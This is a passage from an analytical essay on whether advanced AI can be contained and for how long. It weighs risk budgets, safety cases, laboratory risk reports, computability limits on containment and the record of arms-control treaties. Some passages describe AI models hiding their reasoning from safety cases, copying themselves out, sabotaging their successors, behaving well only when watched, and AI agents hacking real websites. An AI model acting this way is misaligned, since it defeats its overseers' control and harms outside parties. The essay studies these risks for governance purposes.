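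But the protection comes from the same technology that creates the danger, so people have to get through its development before they can benefit. The AI must also stay trustworthy as it changes and have enough power to stop anyone who builds a dangerous rival. Even if it succeeds at all of this, the resulting arrangement may be impossible to reverse.

Good intentions would not be enough either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes how the hazard could rise slowly under a highly capable AI because of side effects it did not foresee. If developers lock in the AI's values before anyone realises that economic growth is adding to the risk, the AI may underestimate the risk and do too little about it. In one version of the model, steady growth adds the same amount to the hazard each year. If that amount were a thousandth of a percentage point (an invented figure), the cumulative risk would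 be only about 5% after a century but more than 99% after a thousand years, so a century of good behaviour would be very weak evidence of long-run safety.

The size of the reward can also make a terrible gamble look attractive. A world stuck at a 20% risk per century has a future worth 4v. If a successful handover lowered the risk to 0.01% per century, the future would be worth 10,000v. By that calculation, even a handover with a 99.9% chance of catastrophe is worth 10v, more than the status quo. The calculation leaves out the option of improving the odds first. If a century's delay carried a 20% risk but raised the chance of a good handover from 50% to 85%, the overall chance of success would rise to 68%. The calculation also gives very little weight to the people a failed handover would kill.

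### If no safe arrangement exists

None of these grounds makes a large fall in risk likely enough to rely on. Some defenders of Ord's view reply that it doesn't need to be likely. If no way of organising an advanced society keeps the risk very low, a very long future is improbable whatever people do now. If there is such a way, it matters a great deal that humanity survives long enough to find it. They therefore think people should ask whether humanity has any real chance of reaching such an arrangement.

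The arithmetic supports this reply unless the chance of a large drop in risk is tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing this century's risk is worth 2,000v in the first case and v in the second, or about 201v on average. If the chance of the drop is only one in 1,000, the average falls to about 3v. At one in a million, the possibility of a safe future adds almost nothing. So Thorstad's conclusion holds only for someone who is very confident that the risk will stay high.

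Such confidence is hard to justify. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Some of the optimism about safe arrangements comes from engineering, where careful design can make some systems far more reliable than their parts. Error-correcting codes, for example, let people send messages almost perfectly over unreliable channels. But these codes work against errors of a known kind, while a hostile AI or government would look for failures the designers had not expected.

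Critics also object to treating the choice as all or nothing. Society might find a middle outcome, short of security in Ord's sense, that keeps the risk at 1% per century. Humanity could then expect to last about 100 more centuries, and removing a 20% risk now would save 20 of them on average, which is a great deal, though far from astronomical.

People also disagree about how high the risk is. In a forecasting tournament that Clancy analysed, specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk from engineered biology about 140 times as high as the one implied by forecasters with good general track records. A gap that large makes it difficult to tell how far the risk would have to fall, or whether it is already low.

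### What this means for containment

Progress on either of Ord's two tasks multiplies the value of progress on the other. If the risk is r this century and r_l in every later century, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r_l. The table compares a tenfold cut in later risk with the complete removal of this century's risk.

| | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk this century | 80v | 800v |
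| No risk this century | 100v | 1,000v |

On these numbers, cutting later risk adds far more. But people can act on this century's risk directly, while Thorstad doubts that anyone today can do much about distant centuries. The best measures may be those that reduce both risks, such as safety research that remains useful, or an AI treaty that leaves behind institutions able to handle the next technology.

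Anyone who wants containment for the sake of the very long future needs a plan for keeping the hazard low after containment ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats existing AI systems as becoming less dangerous during a pause only as safety knowledge grows, so waiting alone is not enough. The plan must also cover engineered pandemics and other dangers, because existential security concerns the total risk. Containment could end once something more reliable replaced it, such as trustworthy AI or a strong international authority.

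The case is much simpler for people who care mainly about those alive now. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be justified by their benefits to the present generation alone, and his argument does not count against those efforts. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction over the next decade by ten percentage points would prevent about 800 million deaths on average, even if the danger returned in the following century.

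## The view that risk must be kept tolerable year after year

Many dangerous technologies are never declared safe. Aircraft still crash, and nuclear regulators accept that a reactor may fail. People keep using these technologies under a limit on risk, which regulators check and sometimes tighten for as long as the technology is in use. Some people want to treat AI the same way. On this view, containment needs no exit condition. It succeeds each year that the risk stays under the limit, and it continues the next year.

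Supporters of this goal don't have to predict when the acute risk period will end or show that the risk will eventually fall almost to zero, both of which are difficult. The goal also suits people who want to keep developing AI, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but that the right choices can make them very small. The view depends heavily on the meaning of "very small", which other industries have defined numerically.

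### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges a power plant partly by the chance of serious damage to its reactor core, with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The benchmark is stricter, at one in 100,000, for accidents that release a lot of radiation before people nearby can leave. The core-damage benchmark can be looser because a containment building may hold the radiation in after the core melts, as it mostly did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

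A reactor with a one-in-10,000 chance of serious core damage each year has only a 0.4% chance over 40 years. But if all of the world's roughly 400 power reactors exactly met that benchmark, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average, and about an 80% chance of at least one in 40 years. The actual record is somewhat worse. At least five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

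Aviation regulators limit the probability of each type of aircraft failure. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, a failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. To set this limit, regulators started from the accident record. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, which gave a target of one in ten million for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed, rather arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

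A manufacturer cannot verify a failure rate of one per billion flight hours through test flights, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together.

A limit per flight hour also allows more crashes as traffic grows. In the 1990s, forecasters warned that if traffic kept growing at the same accident rate, there would eventually be a major crash somewhere almost every week. In 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and American airlines roughly met it. This is probably the best precedent for the view, because the industry tightened its standard before the extra crashes happened.

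### Numerical limits for AI

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of this. AI Impacts calculates in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* that this equaled about 7,000 expected deaths among the people then alive, and vastly more if future generations count.

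Compton's limit applied to a single step. Countries have since carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests. If each had independently carried a three-in-a-million risk, the total risk would have been about 0.6%. But the risks were far from independent, because the laws of physics are the same in every test and the early tests largely showed whether later ones would be safe. A new AI model is a different system from the one before it, so launching one safely is much weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

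Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a yearly limit on extinction risk. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept only a one-in-100-million to one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

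Russell's figure for a meltdown is 1,000 times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage. If he had started from that benchmark and kept the same ratios, his ceiling would have been one in 100,000 to one in a million per year. His conclusion about how far AI exceeds the ceiling implies a present risk of about 0.1% a year, which is lower than some industry leaders' estimates. The same article reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10%, and Amodei put it at 25%. Spread evenly over a decade, Pichai's 10% would be about 1% a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's ceiling.

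The choice of number also matters because this view's goal differs substantially from Ord's only when the tolerable risk is fairly high. At one in 100 million per year, the cumulative risk after a million years would be about 1%, so anyone who kept to Russell's ceiling would have reached Ord's goal of existential security. At one in 10,000 per year, the risk would be about 1% after a century and 63% after 10,000 years.

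Researchers have also tried to adapt the methods behind the industrial limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two frameworks that borrow from nuclear power and aviation, one for identifying and analysing risks and one for managing them from start to finish. It also notes that AI changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model comparable to those an aircraft engineer can look up for a valve.

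In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which AI capabilities would push risk above that level without better safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on those capabilities, because a company can more reliably test whether a model helps people make a pathogen than estimate the chance of a pandemic. This is sensible, but errors in the risk estimates would carry over into the capability thresholds.

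### Safety cases and how long they last

A regulator who has set a limit needs reason to believe that a system meets it. In several industries, the operator provides that reason in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Britain began requiring a safety case for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

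The definition makes a safety case quite narrow. Evidence about one AI model may not apply to its successor. A case for a model that answers customers' questions does not cover the same model when it runs a company's servers. The evidence also goes out of date, because attackers find new tricks and users connect the system to new tools. In Britain, operators of offshore installations must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years. That interval would be far too long for AI, since companies replace their models within months.

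The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, is structured much like a safety case. It rests on eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning harm without leaving visible signs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The argument could therefore stop holding as soon as a company trained a model that was good at hiding its reasoning, and the company might not notice.

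Mowshowitz also objects to using a fixed list of dangers. Anthropic describes eight ways a misaligned model might do lasting damage, such as copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in its successors, and argues that each is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. But Anthropic had prepared for those eight, so its success with them is weak evidence about dangers nobody has thought of. Aviation regulators can't foresee every danger either, but they have decades of crashes to learn from.

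A more basic objection is to using safety cases to control the pace of development. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a rule that lets a company deploy a model only if outside auditors accept its argument that the model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under commercial pressure would therefore approve unconvincing arguments, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. The rule would also miss dangers that arise before deployment, such as the theft of a company's methods.

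Westover accepts that the rule might instead delay AI for too long. Which mistake is more likely depends on who has to prove what. If auditors really halted development whenever an argument was weak, the result would be close to a ban, because good arguments are lacking.

### How laboratories state the risk

The leading companies do not publish a yearly ceiling on existential risk like Russell's. Anthropic has published the most detailed statements, and they describe risk in words rather than probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models as of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The full document assessed one model, Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for the report on 20 August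 2025, about two months before finishing it.

Anthropic began issuing regular risk reports in February 2026. The August report covers the period to 15 July, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its claims still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

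It makes sense to adjust a risk estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If a risk is estimated at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error.

Outside reviewers have found such arguments insufficient. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed another part of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version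 of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. Nuclear and aviation regulators have far more power over the companies they inspect.

A larger problem for a yearly limit is that these ratings have no unit of time. The August report assesses the models that Anthropic had in July, including the unreleased Model 2, and how they might corrupt later models, but it does not estimate the risk from the later models themselves. A reader can't tell whether "low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million, or whether it applies to a month of use or to a model's whole working life.

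The standard can also loosen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic reasons that total risk depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones stop, the least careful will set the pace of development. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed it since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This is a reasonable way for one company to weigh its own effect on the world, but a limit that can be relaxed because of competition is weak.

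### Amodei's proposal for outside control

Laws could prevent this by binding all the companies at once. In the essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlines a law that would require the companies building the most advanced models to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

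Amodei also proposes limiting how quickly AI can be used to build better AI. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt. If each model had to wait this long before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four to six successive models a year.

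In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of the wait if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland welcomes such a delay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the US could not manage without an agreement with China.

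The proposal's last element is the closest to a standing limit on risk. The government would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. An agency with technical staff is better placed than a legislature to choose them, but until the agency does, nobody can say how much risk the law would allow.

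Mowshowitz doubts the assessments would have much force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that he does not know how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not easily game. Embedded evaluators might help, since they could compare the report with what the company does.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and never names a date or condition for ending the rules. But he calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests he expects a safer one to follow. Anthropic's policy likewise aims to keep catastrophic risks low "through a period of rapid advances". Both combine a standing limit with the hope that the acute risk period will end, and neither explains what should happen to the limit if the period doesn't end.

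### Resilience without a number

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary hazardous technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. This would give society time to notice and correct problems.

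They do not propose a ceiling like Russell's, and they think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too speculative to guide policy. They aim for resilience, meaning a society that can absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include stronger computer security, better defences against pandemics, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would help even if AI turned out much less dangerous than people fear.

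Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of policies that restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors. Such a policy fails completely once somebody leaks or copies the technology, and until then it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather defend the places where an attack would do damage. For example, if a criminal uses AI to look for holes in a bank's software, the bank can use AI to find and fix them first.

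They also doubt that a disastrously misaligned AI would take people by surprise. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would probably fail at smaller jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with a larger one. This is a good argument about incompetent systems, but it is weaker for a system that behaves well because it knows people are watching.

Critics of the laboratories reply that industries learned their limits from accidents they survived. The figure of one serious accident per million flight hours came from counting crashes, and engineers could study each one before the next, but nobody could build up such a record of irreversible catastrophes. Like Scher, Westover uses the comparison of a car approaching a cliff, and points out that even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

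Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills that followed the hack or gained urgency from it. The hack also prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and Mowshowitz reports that the company found 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the open internet. In three cases a model had hacked real websites. A recoverable accident had led people to discover others, as the resilience view predicts. But Anthropic had not noticed these accidents at the time, and a resilient society needs to notice an accident while it can still respond.

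The expectation of slow change also looks doubtful in the AI industry, which matters most here. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Hospitals and governments may still take decades to adapt, but if AI speeds up AI research first, the most dangerous systems could arrive before the rest of society has had much practice with the weaker ones.

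### Why a limit on each deployment is not enough

Limiting the risk from each model or deployment does not limit the total risk, which grows with the number of deployments. Suppose each new deployment independently carries a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the American benchmark for one nuclear reactor operating for a year. Companies make ten deployments in the first year, and the number doubles every year. The last column gives the limit per deployment that would keep the combined risk from each year's new deployments at 0.1%.

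| Year | New deployments | Cumulative risk so far | Limit per deployment for a 0.1% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 160 | 3% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 7 | 640 | 12% | 1 in 640,000 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 64% | 1 in 5.12 million |

Every deployment meets the original limit, but catastrophe is still more likely than not within ten years. To hold the yearly risk steady, regulators would have to make the limit per deployment 512 times stricter by the tenth year. By comparison, airlines managed a fivefold improvement in a decade, with a technology they understood well.

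Total risk can keep growing even under a fixed yearly cap, so someone who wants to keep it below 1% forever needs a cap that shrinks over time. For example, regulators could allow a total risk of 0.5% in the first decade and then halve the allowance each decade. The allowances would never add up to more than 1%, however long people used AI.

Regulators can run a risk budget simply by adding up the risks of individual deployments, even if they don't know whether those deployments share the same flaws. The chance that at least one deployment causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. But regulators can rely on this limit only if the individual estimates are correct, and if every company makes the same mistaken assumption about what its models can hide, all the estimates may be too low.

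An authority would also have to manage the risk budget. Companies would need to state their risks as numbers, because ratings such as "low" and "very low" cannot be added together. The authority would have to divide the budget among the companies and refuse further deployments once it was used up. That could mean turning down a model as safe as one it had approved the year before.

The proposed American laws do not go this far. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license outside assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development. According to WLRN, the secretary could do so if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that added a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe with each new model might never meet that test. Its competitors might not either, even as their combined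 risk grew beyond what the public would have accepted at the start.

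## How long containment can be held, and what holding it costs

Every plan described so far depends on keeping some arrangement in force, such as a company's confinement of a model or a treaty between governments, whether for a few months or indefinitely. Some computer scientists argue that no such arrangement can last forever, and the history of arms control suggests that many don't last long. Those most likely to last may also be the most dangerous to live under.

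### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the most pessimistic view. In a June 2024 interview, Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Lex Fridman Podcast). Yampolskiy asked what timeframe he meant, and Fridman said a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that controlling superintelligence was like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

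*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a study of arguments made on that podcast, breaks his reasoning into premises. He argues that AI systems will keep improving and will eventually rewrite themselves. Controlling them permanently would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, which no complex software has done. Mathematical checking cannot guarantee this, in his view, because it never reaches complete certainty and a self-modifying system could store some of its code outside itself. He also argues that an existential risk allows no second attempt.

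*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) adds that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would need one controlled superintelligence before they could control another. Yampolskiy predicts that every safety mechanism will eventually fail, but not that all of them will fail soon. He told Lex Fridman that people can "keep up for a while".

The demand for zero bugs seems too strong. A bug in a control system leads to disaster only if the AI exploits it before anyone fixes it and the other safeguards fail too. The comparison with perpetual motion is also weak, because the laws of physics rule out such a machine, while no known law prevents a hazard from falling quickly enough for its total over time to stay finite. Yampolskiy's best reason to expect that the hazard won't fall this way is that the gap between human and machine intelligence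 will keep growing. This worry is serious, but it doesn't apply if people stop AI from getting smarter.

Yampolskiy favours stopping development, and says "the only way to win this game is not to play it". But a ban is also a security system, so if every security system eventually fails, the ban will too. The people enforcing it would, however, face human opponents rather than a superintelligence, and could recover from many violations.

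Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects people to find countermeasures to each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. For example, personal AI assistants could block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people can recover from its failures. If LeCun is right that people can recover, containment can last a long time without being perfect.

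### What the computability proofs rule out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof. The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

If a procedure could always tell whether a program would harm people, it could also be used to tell whether any program T stops. Someone could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program, so the harm-detecting procedure cannot exist.

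To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input includes the state of the world. They call it containable only if some strategy would block it whenever it was going to harm people and otherwise let it act. No single algorithm can do this in every case.

This definition makes the result narrower than the paper's title. The proof concerns people who want to use a superintelligence and to separate its harmful actions perfectly from its harmless ones. It doesn't rule out preventing all harm by never switching the machine on, so it doesn't apply to a ban.

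In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected more broadly that the proof covers arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The Centre also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since engineers could in principle build an AI that does not.

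*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers might start with a finite set of components they had proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They could build infinitely many safe systems this way. In one simple design, a filter checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

The filter can judge an output only if the system finishes producing it, so the guarantee requires a system that always stops. A language model that stops after each answer may never stop when run in an open-ended loop, as AI agents are. Checking every possible input in advance is infeasible, because even a 1,000-bit input has about 10^301 possible values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking is NP-hard even for simple networks that always stop, so no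 known method can do it quickly in every case. Somebody also has to write a filter that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

The result most relevant to time horizons comes from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), which concerns a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. Suppose a program must never perform a certain action. Watching a program run will catch any violation, because each one happens at a definite moment, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program, because a violation could still come at the next step.

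One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers greater than 2 and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. The gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as permanently safe.

If the rule covers only a fixed period, such as the program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can always reach the right answer, so in this respect a bounded goal is easier to verify than a permanent one. But any gatekeeper that is always right must take almost as long as the period itself to check some programs, so it may save little time over running them. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that hard cases arise mainly when someone constructs them deliberately. This is reassuring about ordinary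 software, but much less so about an AI that is trying to mislead its inspectors.

None of these proofs gives a probability of failure. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate. The risk from even a tiny rate would add up over many decisions unless the rate kept falling fast enough. In an earlier draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they noted that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident in them for all practical purposes. They were unsure whether anyone could be as confident in a superintelligence.

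### The record of other regimes

Past attempts to control dangerous technology are better evidence of how long containment might last. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. According to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), the treaty took effect in 2011 for a ten-year term, and the two countries extended it by five years in 2021.

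The New START treaty started to fail well before it ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that inspections and data exchanges stopped, though Russia and the United States both said they still observed the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. An American official said extending it would not have benefited the United States, because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons.

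Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries were not talking. New START was damaged first by a war over something else and then by the rise of a third power. Either could also damage an AI treaty between the United States and China.

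The Iran nuclear deal failed much faster. Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the deal took effect in January 2016. President Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In the summer of 2025, the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Scher cites these strikes as a precedent for using force against dangerous AI projects.

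Nuclear test bans have a mixed record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal moratorium from 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In 1963, the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. No member has openly broken it. The treaty probably lasted partly because it allowed underground tests, so its members could keep developing weapons. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, but it has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

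The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. President Kennedy had worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but today only nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal, but it has not stopped it entirely. A ban on superintelligence with the same record would fail if, as Scher argues, a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

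Confining smallpox is the closest parallel to confining an AI system. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Less than a year later Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through the building's ducts, but a court later found the university not guilty of breaking safety law, and experts still disagree about how she caught it. Laboratories then destroyed or gave up their stocks, and since 1984 only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held any. Neither has caused a known infection, but in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington.

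These cases allow a rough estimate of how often containment fails. The table shows the time from each regime's start to its first serious failure, or to the end of 2026 if it has had none. It lists the period after the Birmingham infection separately because laboratories handled the virus much more strictly from then on.

| Regime | Period | Years | First serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | 3 | Soviet Union resumed testing |
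| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963–2026 | 63 | None in the open |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970–2003 | 33 | North Korea withdrew |
| Smallpox stocks before the Birmingham infection | 1977–1978 | 1 | Laboratory infection |
| Smallpox stocks since then | 1978–2026 | 48 | None known |
| New START | 2011–2023 | 12 | Russia suspended participation |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | United States withdrew |

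That makes five failures in 162 years, or about 3% a year. At a constant 3%, a regime would have about a 73% chance of lasting ten years, 25% of lasting 45 years and 5% of lasting a century. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a long halt, because in the earlier comparison between Plan A and a 40-year halt, the halt was the better choice only if the yearly chance of collapse was below about 0.8%.

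However, the estimate is very uncertain because there have been so few failures. The true failure rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 7% a year. The chance of lasting 45 years is 64% at the low end of that range and 4% at the high end.

The rate also depends on which cases are counted. Leaving out the two that have not failed raises it to about 10% a year. Counting New START as intact until it expired, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as still intact, lowers it to about 2%. The list also omits agreements that governments never reached, and it probably misses secret violations. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. Many experts suspect that a flash over the ocean south of Africa in 1979 was a secret nuclear test by a member of the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

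The regimes may not share a single failure rate. Three failed within about three years, while the other four had only two failures in 156 years, or about 1.3% a year. Perhaps some arrangements are fragile from the start, and those fail in the first few years. But the 1.3% figure leaves out the early failures after the fact, which could make containment look more durable than it is.

None of these failures was an existential catastrophe. The Birmingham outbreak killed one person before doctors stopped it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force after North Korea left. The 3% is therefore an estimate of how often containment fails, and the chance of a catastrophe in any year would be lower if people could repair the damage in time.

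### Why AI is different

The hardware for advanced AI is unusually easy to monitor. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could track almost every new chip from the start. Chip production is already nearly as concentrated as the smallpox virus, which became safer when only two laboratories held it. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they can use as much power as a small city. A typical AI chip in 2025 used about as much as an average home.

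Countries may also have less reason to cheat. Scher points out that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. This risk deters cheating only if governments believe in it, and a government that thought it could control a superintelligence might still see cheating as the way to win.

Other features make AI much harder to contain. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and even a careful inventory would show nothing missing. Nobody could reliably destroy every copy afterwards. Private companies also do most of the work, and far more money is at stake than in earlier treaties. Scher compares AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out in 1987, and guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

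Containment also gets harder over time. Suppose a dangerous system costs $10 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. It would cost about $10 million after ten years and about $10,000 after 20. Inspectors could start by watching a few companies and governments but would eventually have to watch millions of people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, warns that as AI able to assist with research spreads, more groups would also be able to do advanced work, making a pause harder to coordinate.

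A ban on AI research would slow this fall in costs. Scher counts only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview. But interviews will reveal much less once AI systems do most of the research. The yearly risk of failure is therefore unlikely to stay constant. It may be low while advanced AI requires very large data centres, then rise unless enforcement becomes much stricter.

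### Surveillance and global governance

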